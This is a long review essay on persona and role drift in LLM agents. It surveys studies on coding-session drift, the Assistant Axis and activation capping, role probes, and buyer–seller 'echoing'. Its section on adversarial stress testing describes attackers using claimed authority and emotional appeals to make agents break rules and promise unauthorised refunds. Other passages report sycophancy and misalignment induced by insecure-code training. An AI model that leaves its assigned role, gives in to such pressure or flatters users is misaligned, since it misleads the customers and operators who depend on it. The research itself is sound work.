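| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

The three models that changed did so within 25 steps, and they changed little or not at all over the next 1,475. Most of these figures have a margin of error of around 0.4, so the ups and downs after step 25 mean little. Sonnet 4.5 answered differently after a single message, so "drift" is an odd word for its change.

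The full set of 57 sessions, tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. The gap was present at the first of ten checkpoints and shrank slightly afterwards. The model usually saw only a fixed-size window of the session, which could have hidden a slow effect of length. But when Ding and colleagues supplied the full text, the gap changed by only 0.01 points from start to end. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models stayed close to the assistant persona in coding conversations of up to 15 turns. The sessions here were longer, but that can't be the whole reason for the different result, because the change came so early.

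Coding agents save space by replacing older history with a summary, which is called compaction. This did not seem to give the model a fresh start. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, within the 0.08 that Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as no change. That margin is generous, because the average gap for Sonnet 5 was only about 0.17. But in the long session, where the gaps were bigger, compaction raised them about as often as it lowered them.

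Newer models differ even more. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra, which is indistinguishable from zero. Greater general capability evidently doesn't ensure that a model keeps to its role.

### Is this the loss of a role?

When Ding and colleagues shuffled a session or swapped in an unrelated one, Sonnet 5 changed about as much as it did after the original. So text of this general kind is enough to produce the effect, regardless of what happened in a particular session. The 23 models, including those made by other companies, also all read a transcript that a Claude model had produced. Some of them may just have continued in its style, and the study doesn't show how far they would drift in sessions of their own.

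Measured drift also depends on the questions asked. Ding and colleagues used 25 questions, and 22 of the 23 models changed less on the full set than on the five about coding. In six models that drifted clearly, the gap was only 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?", compared with 0.63 on questions about the model's relationship with the user. The models still identified themselves correctly but expressed opinions and feelings more readily. A front-desk agent that says it likes kettles has broken no rule in its role contract, so a high drift gap is weak evidence that the agent would also promise a refund too early.

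The measured size of the effect also depends on the judge. On the long session, scoring by GPT-5 and by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same average gap of 0.32 across 19 models. But across the 57 sessions, scores from five judges from different model families put Sonnet 5's gap anywhere from −0.12 to 0.17, with a consensus of 0.04, or about 1% of the scale. The judges' scores did consistently show that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 changed more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so the ranking of models is more trustworthy than any single score.

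### The reminder exchange

Ding and colleagues then tried to bring back the assistant's manner with a short scripted exchange before the question. The user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user, then asks for a one-line command with no explanation. The script also supplies the assistant's replies. The exchange takes about 78 tokens.

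They compared it with three placebo exchanges, which had the same layout but contained nothing about the persona. The scores are for Sonnet 5 in ten sessions:

| Added to the session | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder exchange | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions, stated twice | 2.99 |

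The reminder raised the score almost to its maximum, but the placebos also produced some of that gain, from a quarter with note headings to almost half with numbered lists, so part of the effect comes from interrupting the session with any short, orderly exchange. Stating the instructions before the session and again just before the question, without the demonstration, worked slightly better than the reminder exchange.

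The rest of the gain is hard to interpret because the reminder largely gives away the answers. It states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and one of the questions then asks what kind of code the model finds beautiful. The reminder also raised models' scores well above their starting levels. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler and 3.00 after the reminder, and Opus 4.1, which hadn't drifted, went from 0.88 to 2.77. Ding and colleagues describe the exchange as a general boost to compliance, not a specific cure for drift.

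A builder can still make use of an identity reminder. In Sonnet 4.5, its effect lasted through 20 further exchanges, the most tested in that experiment. In four Claude models, the reminder scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher when it appeared as a recent exchange than when the same text was in the system prompt. A reminder of the session's original goal had a much smaller effect, which faded.

### Effects on the work

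The change in manner came with worse instruction-following when the model had no tools. Ding and colleagues asked for one command on a single line, with no introduction and no formatting. The four Claude models complied less often after a real session than after filler, by 18 to 53 percentage points. Their answers were also typically 1.5 to 10 times as long. A program checked the answers, so these figures don't depend on a judge.

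Models followed stricter rules more reliably. When the instruction asked for a single word, or for exact text in JSON, a common data format, Sonnet 4.6 answered the same way after real sessions as after filler. The refund desk's reviewer should therefore give its verdict as one of two exact words. Sonnet 5 had more trouble with longer formats. It passed 82% of tests after real sessions, and most failures were correct answers wrapped in extra formatting. The reminder raised the pass rate to 90% and a placebo raised it to 89%, so the text about the persona made no measurable difference here.

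The result was the opposite for tool use. Ding and colleagues cut the long session at 25 points where the agent was about to call a tool, and scored how closely a model's next call matched the details of the real one, such as the file name. Three models did better after the text of that session than after an equally long session about something else. For Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 0.324 when the earlier text concerned the same type of task as the next step, and 0.024 when it didn't. The session probably helped because it contained the file names and error messages the model needed, not because the model had drifted.

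The evidence for that gain is weak because each comparison needs a usable tool call from both versions, which left 17 pairs for one model and 11 for each of the others. If unusable calls count as zero, the gain is statistically significant for only one of the three models. The result still shows why a builder can't just delete the history every few steps, since the same text that changes the model's manner also contains the customer's order number.

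### Ten turns under attack

None of the people in these studies were trying to pull the model out of its role. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation*, Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues (2026) had one model try to pull another out of its role. The target played a healthcare assistant, a financial adviser or a customer support agent. The support agent must not share personal data, promise unauthorised refunds or change an account without checking the customer's identity, rules that would also suit the refund desk. The attacker used tactics such as claiming authority, appealing to emotion and creating confusion, and adapted them to the target's replies.

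Each conversation had ten turns. The team tested the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, in three roles under two types of attack, and ran each combination three times, which made 18 conversations. The team also tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only as the healthcare assistant. All three models are old, and the sample is small.

The support agent scored 0.867 for overall robustness, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the attacker only tried to talk it out of its role, and 0.693 when the attacker could mix tactics. The healthcare assistant did worst, scoring 0.837 and 0.634 under the same two conditions. Models typically abandoned their roles after turn 5. They rarely broke their rules in the first three turns, but broke them much more often after turn 6.

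The design partly explains this timing, because the attacker favoured milder tactics in the first three turns and could use all its tactics later. Every conversation also included some kind of attack, so there is no ordinary ten-turn conversation to compare with. A model might have failed at turn 7 because the pressure had built up, because the attacks had become stronger, or because the conversation had grown long.

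The scoring is also crude because it relies on matching keywords, so the phrase "to be honest" counts as a sign of leaving the role. Thirty percent of the role fidelity score depends on how often the model uses words typical of the role. An agent that broke no rules and never left its role, but used only a quarter of the expected vocabulary, would score 0.775 (0.4 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.3). Three experts who scored 60 turns by hand mostly agreed with the automatic scores, with a correlation of 0.82 for role fidelity, so the automatic scores do have some validity.

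### Slow, early or late

These studies find different timings partly because they measure different things. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models a role that differs from the assistant persona, and over many rounds the models moved back towards that persona. Ding and colleagues started with the assistant persona and found that models took on the manner of the surrounding text instead, which can happen as soon as there is any such text. In the stress test, the timing depends largely on the attacker's schedule.

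A slow decline may also stop. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift settled at a steady level instead of growing without limit, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. Ding and colleagues describe the dialogues in that study as eight to ten turns long, so the results can't show what happens after a hundred turns. But together with the flat curves from the coding sessions, they make it doubtful that a model always gets worse the longer it runs.

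What a builder should do depends on when the role fails. If the front-desk agent's role fades slowly, shorter conversations or a repeated role prompt should help. If it changes within the first few messages, starting a new conversation helps very little, because the role will soon change there too. If it fails only under pressure, the agent will pass a friendly five-turn test even if it would give in to an angry customer at turn 7. The shop can find out which case applies by copying real conversations at several points, including early ones, and asking the agent in each copy for a refund that the reviewer hasn't approved.

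## Why do models leave their roles?

A role that fades over a hundred rounds and a manner that changes after one message probably have different causes. The role prompt may lose influence as the conversation grows. Training may pull the model back towards the assistant persona. The model may lose track of who wrote which text, or it may go along with whoever it is talking to. Several of these explanations could apply in the same conversation. The evidence for them ranges from measurements inside models to plausible guesses.

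### Dilution of the role prompt

Suppose the front-desk agent's role prompt is 200 tokens long and each round of conversation adds 300 tokens. After one round, the prompt makes up 200 of 500 tokens, or 40% of the input. After eight rounds it makes up 200 of 2,600, or about 8%, and after a hundred rounds less than 1%. If the model weighted every token equally, the prompt's influence would shrink at the same rate.

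Models don't weight tokens equally. To produce each new token, a model uses many attention heads, each of which spreads a total weight of 1 over all the tokens so far. Li and colleagues added up the weight that one head gave to the system prompt:

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

Here *α* is the weight on token *i* when the model has reached token *t*, and |*s*| is the number of tokens in the prompt. If the weights were even, *π* would fall steadily as the model writes. For example, a 200-token prompt with 40% of the attention at the start of a 300-token reply would have 25% at the end. Instead, *π* stayed almost flat during each reply and dropped sharply between replies, so the loss came with the other party's messages rather than the model's own words. Li and colleagues call this attention decay.

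One explanation of why models leave their roles uses a simplified mathematical model in which every token is a direction in space. Text that the language model writes stays within the narrow range of directions set by the prompt, while text from outside adds new directions and widens the range. The proof leaves out several parts of a real language model, and some of it assumes that the other party's words are random, which isn't true of a customer's words.

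Li and colleagues say their measurements show only that attention decay and drift occur together. The link is also indirect, because they plotted attention for a single head in a 7-billion-parameter model, over 12 conversations, but measured drift in a 70-billion-parameter model. Something else could cause both decay and drift. For example, the other party's text might both change what the model is likely to write next and draw attention away from the prompt.

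A further test of the idea used a method called split-softmax to artificially raise the model's attention to its prompt. The method replaces the prompt's share of attention, *π*, with *π* to the power *k*, with *k* between 0 and 1, and scales down the weight on everything else to match. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 40% becomes 63% and a share of 8% becomes 28%, so the boost is relatively larger where attention has fallen further. LLaMA2-chat-70B then kept to its prompts better, but its MMLU accuracy fell as the boost grew.

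This shows that extra attention to a prompt strengthens its effect, but not that lost attention caused the drift. Turning up a radio makes it easier to hear in a noisy room, even if the volume never fell. Early in the conversation, split-softmax also did better than repeating the prompt, but later it did worse. If attention decay were the whole problem, split-softmax should do well late, because its boost grows as attention falls. However, repetition also adds more copies of the prompt as the conversation continues, which gives it an advantage.

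Length alone doesn't explain some of the other results. Over the same number of rounds, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models slipped out of character faster when users asked for ordinary help than when they interviewed the character. In coding sessions, Ding and colleagues found that real text changed models' manner more than filler of the same length. They didn't test whether the text outweighed a role prompt, so their result doesn't rule out dilution for assigned roles, but it shows that the content of the text matters as well as the amount.

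*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an argument by Patel and colleagues (2026) that attention in language models lacks executive control, the ability to concentrate harder on the task as distractions increase. On that view, a long conversation weakens the role when it contains material that competes with the role prompt, and harmless padding should weaken it less.

### The pull of the assistant persona

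The results from Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that ordinary requests for help make models return to the assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this persona inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They wrote five role prompts for each of 275 character types, such as editor, reviewer, jester and ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per character, and an LLM judge filtered out the answers that were out of character.

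The researchers then recorded each model's activations, the long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, and averaged them over the answers it gave as each character. This turned each character into one point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most, gave much the same leading direction in all three models. Bards, tricksters and ghosts lay towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The models' ordinary answers, with no character assigned, lay almost at the far end of the reviewers' side.

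Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis by taking the average activation for the ordinary answers and subtracting the average for all the fully played characters. Any later reply has a position on this axis, a number that is high when the reply's activations resemble those of the default assistant.

They tested whether the axis affects behaviour by pushing the model's activations along it while the model wrote. When Qwen was prompted to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant's end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing towards the assistant's end made models less likely to comply when a role prompt cast them as a harmful character. The axis therefore influences how fully a model takes on a role, as well as correlating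 with it.

Part of this seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues applied the axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Pushing the models towards the assistant end of the axis produced more completions about being a therapist or consultant and fewer about having a religious purpose.

At the refund desk, the reviewer's role is close to the model's default assistant character, which should make it easy to keep. But the model may also carry over the assistant's helpfulness, which could be a problem because a reviewer has to be able to refuse refunds. The role of a complaining customer is presumably further from the default character, which would fit the finding that agents playing customers echo more often than agents playing sellers.

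### Which conversations move a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues next tracked models through 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Three stronger models took turns playing the user. The models under test had no system prompt, so this experiment measures drift from the assistant persona, not from an assigned role.

| Subject | Movement along the axis |
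|---|---|
| Coding help | Slight, within the assistant's normal range |
| Writing help | Slight, within the assistant's normal range |
| Emotional support, as in therapy | Large, away from the assistant |
| Philosophy of AI and its self-awareness | Large, away from the assistant |

The meaning of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the model's next reply was to the assistant role, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the assistant role. Personal confessions, requests to write in a particular voice and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away. Models therefore seem to drift mostly because the user's messages change during the conversation, rather than because the role steadily weakens.

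The same effect can make a model leave its role. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its activations moved far from the assistant's range. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. The activations returned to the assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier ones.

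It's good that the model dropped the broker role, but a model playing a simulated customer could drop its role the same way. If the front-desk agent asks the customer to explain step by step what happened to the kettle, that is the kind of request that tends to make a model answer as an assistant. This evidence comes from one conversation with one model, though it agrees with the results from Luz de Araujo and colleagues.

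*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that the assistant is an incompletely defined character, which models fill in with patterns from their training. If so, in a conversation with no human, the model's character would settle into whatever mode training reinforced most.

### Activation capping

A model far from the assistant's end is somewhat more likely to give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues put a model in one of the 275 roles and then asked it a harmful question. The distance of its first reply from the assistant correlated moderately with how often it gave a harmful answer (0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both lay about equally far from the assistant.

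Activation capping prevents the model from moving too far along the axis. At each chosen layer, it changes the activation *h* as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the activation's position on it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *τ* is 10. An activation at 12 gives min(2, 0) = 0, so nothing changes. An activation at 7 gives min(−3, 0) = −3, and subtracting −3 times *v* moves it up to 10. Only the activation's position on the axis changes.

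Lu and colleagues set *τ* close to the assistant's average position and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a character to obtain harmful answers, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, though Anthropic, which supported the research, reports roughly 50% in its summary. Scores on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. However, the team used the same prompts and tests to choose the best of many settings, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones.

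The method also requires access to the model's activations, which a company that uses a model through an API doesn't have. And it protects only the assistant persona. Capped Qwen still accepted the role of information broker, but it refused the user's requests or suggested legal alternatives. A model with the same cap would probably be too honest to simulate a fraudulent customer, so capping suits a front-desk agent much better than the components that test it.

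### Why coding looked stable in one study and not in another

Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations kept models near the default assistant, while Ding and colleagues found that many models changed their manner in a coding session, often early on. Both findings could be true because the studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues took activations from the model's replies to coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues asked a personal question and scored the manner of the answer. A model could write code as the default assistant would and still answer a question about its favourite language like a coworker.

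Personal questions also resemble the kind of message that moved models furthest in Lu and colleagues' conversations. The question can't explain the whole drift gap, because Ding and colleagues asked the same question after the filler. But it may reveal a difference that a request for code would hide.

The two studies also used different text. One used conversations written by a model playing the user, and the other used recordings of real work, full of tool output and another model's prose. They also tested different sets of models. Llama 3.3 70B was stable in both studies, so the choice of models may explain some of the disagreement.

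### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more general account of where the assistant comes from. A language model first trains on raw text, learning to predict what all sorts of people and fictional characters would write. Later training selects one of these characters, the assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say the idea isn't new and credit Shanahan and colleagues, among others.

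The best evidence that training examples teach a model what character to play comes from training on odd examples. Training a model to insert security holes into code can also make it express a wish to harm people, although the examples never mention this. On this view, the change occurs because a malicious character is a plausible author of insecure code that nobody requested. If the training examples include a request for insecure code, the same code suggests only a character who follows instructions, and the wider change doesn't appear.

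The same reasoning can apply to role drift. Each line of a conversation is evidence about which character is speaking. If the simulated customer once thanks the agent and proposes a solution, that line is more typical of an assistant than of an angry customer, and it makes another such line more likely. Marks and colleagues similarly note that a single reply that starts by complying with a request will tend to keep complying.

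They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a harmful request. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the trained model gave more probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task, while the base version stayed close to even. The assistant's preferences thus affected text that the model was writing as somebody else. They may also affect a user simulator, such as a simulated customer, even if it never says anything that sounds like an assistant.

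Persona selection is hard to disprove as an explanation of drift. When a model behaves unlike any character, for example by calling a correct sum incorrect and then correct in the same answer, Marks and colleagues suggest that it is trying to play the assistant and doing it badly. That may be right, but an account that can explain exceptions this way supports fewer firm predictions. They cite the Assistant Axis as direct evidence for their view, but Lindsey is an author of both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and they expect that much heavier later training could make models less like characters.

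### Working out who is speaking

A model also has to keep track of which text came from whom. Ye and colleagues measured this with role probes, small classifiers that estimate a message's role from the model's activations. To train the probes, they took 250 passages of web text for each model and placed every passage under each of five labels: system, user, reasoning (which some models write out before replying), assistant and tool. Because the words were identical under all five labels, the probe could learn only how the labels themselves affect the activations. In ordinary conversations, user messages also sound like users, so a probe trained on them could learn to recognize the style instead of the label.

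They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to "reasoning" for the text the model had written as reasoning.

| Labels on the conversation | Probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labelled as user | 85% |

With correct labels, the user's text scored 3% and the assistant's replies 5%, so the probe could tell both from reasoning. But the label made almost no difference to text that sounded like reasoning, which registered as reasoning even when labeled as the user's. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with 200 real conversations and four models. When they put the tool label on text written by users, the probability of "user" was still 76% to 88%.

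Injected commands, which are instructions that an outsider has placed in text the model reads, succeed more often when this confusion is high.

This could explain echoing. The model playing the customer receives its own lines labeled as the assistant's and the agent's lines labeled as the user's, the reverse of how they sound. If style outweighs the label, the model may treat the agent's polite replies as its own earlier words and continue in the same voice. Ye and colleagues did not test this, but they speculate that an enthusiastic product page could make a model more enthusiastic even if the page contains no commands. A similar effect could explain why the models in the coding sessions took on the manner of the surrounding text.

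The probes cover only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they assume that a message role corresponds to a direction in the activations. They can also detect information that the model doesn't use, though there is some evidence that it does use the role information. In 160 prompts whose system and user instructions conflicted, the probe readings helped predict whether the model followed the user's instruction. Given one case where it did and one where it didn't, a prediction based on the readings would correctly identify which was which 74% of the time, compared with 59% for one based on the number of tokens.

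The probes are also relevant to dilution. Ye and colleagues stripped the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labelled system prompt 100 tokens in. The probes classified the unlabelled text at the very start almost entirely as system text, but scored the labelled system prompt at about 5% on the same measure. In gpt-oss-20b, then, whether text is represented as system text depends much more on how near it is to the beginning than on whether it has the system label.

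This finding can't explain why a short role prompt loses influence over many rounds. In a model of this kind, a token's activations depend only on the text before it, so the prompt at the top has the same activations after round eight as after round one. The finding matters more for a role prompt of several pages, because the model may not represent its later rules as system text. It also means a reminder inserted halfway through a conversation may lack a system message's authority, although the reminder exchange in the coding sessions worked well without it.

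### Agreeing with the other party

Developers train chat models partly on people's judgements of their replies, and people tend to like being agreed with. Models can therefore become sycophantic, agreeing with a user when they shouldn't. A front-desk agent could make a promise because a customer keeps demanding one, and a simulated customer with a firm complaint could become grateful as soon as the agent offers something. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that sycophancy may make drift worse, but bases this on how models are trained, not on an experiment that separates sycophancy from other causes.

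Such an experiment would be difficult because the assistant persona is itself agreeable. A customer who accepts a poor offer might be going along with the agent or might have reverted to the assistant persona. One conversation in *The Assistant Axis* suggests that a model can become more agreeable while moving away from that persona. A simulated user kept insisting that Qwen was conscious, and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen answered cautiously at first but ended by calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", which Lu and colleagues describe as sycophantic. By then it had moved away from the assistant's end of the axis. When they capped its activations to hold it closer to the assistant persona and replayed the user's messages, Qwen stayed cautious. If agreeing were simply part of that persona, the capping should not have reduced it.

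A model might also change character to keep someone talking. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that a developer has trained to hold users' attention. It could learn to switch characters until it found one that engaged the user. Each character would seem consistent while it lasted, and none would need to aim to hold the user's attention. This is a thought experiment, but it gives a shop a reason to care how its supplier trained the model, since a front-desk agent needs to be able to end a conversation.

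### Separating the causes at the refund desk

If the simulated customer keeps dropping her complaint around round eight, the shop can change one thing about the conversation at a time and see whether she still drops it.

| Change to the test | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Replace the earlier rounds with meaningless text of the same length | She still drops the complaint, which points to dilution |
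| Have the same model play the front-desk agent in an equally long conversation | It keeps that role, which points to the pull of the assistant |
| Rewrite the agent's messages so that they make the same offers but don't sound like an assistant | She keeps complaining, which points to confusion over who is speaking |
| Have the agent encourage her to complain more | She complains more, which points to agreement with the other party |

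The last test is useful because a model playing the customer would start helping if it had returned to the assistant persona, even when the agent invited it to be difficult. Each version needs dozens of runs, and the results may overlap because one change can affect two causes. For example, rewriting the agent's messages could make the model less likely both to return to the assistant persona and to mistake those messages for its own.

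## What happens when two models in different roles talk to each other?

If a front-desk agent starts complaining about its own delivery as if it were the customer, a human customer will probably object, but a model playing the customer may carry on, and the conversation can still end in a valid refund. The problem also matters outside testing, because Google, IBM and Cisco have all published protocols that let one organisation's agents deal directly with another's.

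### Buyers and sellers

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) paired a customer agent with a seller agent in three kinds of trade: hotel bookings, car sales and orders for industrial supplies. Each agent had its own role prompt and tools, and a private score to maximise. The hotel agent could look up rooms and make a booking, while the customer agent could evaluate offers and save them. The agents shared only the text of their messages.

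The agents' goals only partly conflicted. The hotel agent earned points for profit and the customer agent for staying under budget, but both could gain from a better room at a higher price. A fourth setting, a medical check-up with a doctor and a patient, had no money at stake.

The team tested 22 customer models, counting different reasoning settings of one model separately, against three sellers. The 66 pairings produced more than 2,500 conversations, or about ten for each pairing in each setting. Ten conversations are too few to show much about any one pairing, so the useful results combine many conversations.

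### One hotel booking

In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the customer and GPT-4o the hotel. The customer's task in the published role prompt is to book one night in a king bed with Wi-Fi, for at most $150. The customer gains a point for every dollar under the budget and loses one for every dollar over. Breakfast and late checkout are worth three points each.

The hotel agent offered to add late checkout to Room 103 for another $20, which brought the price to $160. The customer agent replied that it had saved the offer "for you", told the hotel which room it would be getting, and asked, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today", rather than accepting, refusing or haggling as a customer might. The hotel agent did not question the reply and confirmed the booking at $160.

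Under the published scoring, the customer agent gained three points from late checkout but lost 20 in exchange, so the extra made its deal 17 points worse. The echoing may not have caused the loss, since an agent that kept its role might have accepted the same offer.

Other examples from the study had different consequences. In a second hotel booking, the customer agent wrote, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!", but it had already got its room for $140, so the slip didn't affect the price. In a car sale, the seller asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The buyer replied as if it were the dealer, "I can include the backup camera for you", and set the total at $35,000. The seller accepted, which saved the buyer $1,000.

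### How often it happened

Shekkizhar and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether either agent had taken on the other's role in each completed conversation. They report rates of 5% to 70% in the three trades, depending on the model and the setting.

| Model playing the customer | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% to 73% |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
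| GPT-4.1 | 5% to 13% |
| GPT-5 | 2% to 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |

The two Llama models are smaller and older than most of the others, yet they echoed less than many of them, so size and general ability don't explain the differences.

Reasoning before each reply made little difference. Models that reasoned echoed in 32.8% of conversations and models that didn't in 37.7%, and the rate was almost the same at low, medium and high effort (32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9%). In their reasoning, models rarely checked their role, such as whether a sentence sounded like something a seller would write. In one supply negotiation, o3 reasoned about asking suppliers for quotes and then sent a formal letter offering to sell the supplier 100,000 battery cells.

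Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which Shekkizhar and colleagues take as a sign that the role weakens as the conversation gets longer. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so echoing typically began about four fifths of the way through, around when the parties were settling the deal. Both hotel examples fit this pattern. Once the hotel has confirmed a booking, the customer has little left to say, and a model trained as an assistant may use an assistant's closing lines. Testing longer negotiations with the same ending would show whether length or the closing stage matters more.

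Customer agents echoed more often than sellers in all three trades. The proposed reason is that training prepares models to serve customers and rarely to act as one. But the comparison somewhat favors the sellers, because the team chose the three seller models partly for how little they echoed, while the customers included the worst performers. The published judge prompt for hotels also lists four signs of a customer speaking as the hotel and barely mentions the reverse. Some of the difference is probably real, because GPT-4o, one of the three sellers, echoed in 58% of car sales when tested as a customer.

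In the medical setting, only GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini 2.5 models (15% to 18%) and Llama 3.1 8B (30%) echoed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing a patient, reviewed its own blood sugar readings and told the doctor, "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like". Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's authority keeps the two roles apart. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, since it echoed almost three times as often here as in the trades.

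### Better prompts and two attempted fixes

The team wrote three versions of each role prompt. The shortest prompt for the hotel customer did little more than identify the model as a customer agent. The second added an instruction to act as someone who needs a room and wants good value. The third stated that the model represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations across the three versions, and results for the OpenAI models were mixed.

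Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude from this that echoing isn't just a product of poor prompts, but their own prompts weaken that conclusion. "Customer agent" can mean someone who works in customer service. All three versions of the prompt also told the customer, "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which is an instruction for a hotel clerk. These lines may partly explain why a model playing the customer would start selling rooms. The tests show that adding a few sentences doesn't fix a confusing role prompt, but they leave open how often models echo when the whole prompt is clear.

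Changing the message format worked better. The team required each reply to have two fields, one for a short description of the agent's role and one for the message. The program passed on only the message. Writing "customer booking a room" before every reply reduced echoing to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet 4 models.

The team couldn't test the format on the Gemini models, which included the model that echoed most, so comparing 33% with 9% doesn't show how much the format reduces echoing. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were also near or below 9% in some settings without it, so the gain must have come mainly from models that echoed more, such as GPT-4o. The fix is still attractive for builders because it adds a few tokens per message and the other party never sees the extra field.

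The other attempt failed. Every few turns, the program added the agent's role description to the end of the agent's last message, under a heading about reasserting its identity. The agents then copied the heading into new messages. One customer agent told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed, offered further help and finished with "You are a customer agent." The reminder had come after the agent slipped out of its role, and the agent imitated it as it did other text in the conversation. A reminder that worked in the coding sessions was a separate exchange with the user, so where a program inserts a reminder seems to matter a good deal.

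### What the scores leave out

Human reviewers checked 150 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 91.1% of them. That is good agreement, but the measured rate of echoing still depends heavily on the choice of judge. On one set of conversations, the rate was 28.0% with GPT-4o as judge, 38.3% with gpt-oss-120b (listed as "GPT-120B"), 40.9% with Claude Haiku and 46.2% with GPT-4.1.

Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that GPT-4o may have underestimated the problem because it was the most cautious judge. But in the sample that people checked, GPT-4o flagged about a tenth more conversations than the reviewers did (recall of 95.1% divided by precision of 86.7%), which suggests that it overestimated the problem. The judges that flagged even more were therefore probably too strict. The ranking of models is more reliable than the percentages, and low rates like GPT-5's may be mostly judge error, which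 a tester can estimate and correct for.

The team looked for echoing only in the 93.2% of runs that ended in a deal, so the study would have missed any cases where echoing prevented one. Its introduction and conclusion put the 93% figure next to the echoing, which makes it sound as though 93% of echoing conversations closed a deal. All the echoing conversations in the results ended in a deal, because the team didn't check the other runs.

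It also does not compare the deals made by echoing agents with those made by agents that kept their roles. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that outcomes varied widely within a single set-up and give examples, but the average financial cost of echoing remains unknown.

A high completion rate can hide poor results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had models bargain as buyers and suppliers and compared them with a mathematical benchmark for ideal bargainers who lack some information about each other. The models closed 98.9% of deals but took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for the benchmark. After accounting for the value lost to delay, they kept 66.2% of the available value, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark. The study didn't measure echoing, so this loss may have nothing to do with roles.

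### Rewriting the history for each speaker

The Salesforce study used only models from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have repeated it on the frontier models of 2026. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) comes closest to a later replication. It describes a system for generating large numbers of artificial conversations, in which a "client" with an invented background, such as an anxious 40-year-old with money worries, talks to a "responder". The models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, in all nine pairings.

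Luo and Laban suspected that part of the problem lay in how programs store the conversation. A program may keep one transcript with fixed labels and show it to both models. Whichever labels it uses, they can be right for only one of them. Their method, egocentric context projection, stores who wrote each line and adds the labels only when a particular model is about to reply. For a conversation at the refund desk, it would work like this:

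| Writer of the line | Label in one shared transcript | What the customer model gets | What the front-desk model gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | User | Self | Partner |
| Front-desk agent | Assistant | Partner | Self |

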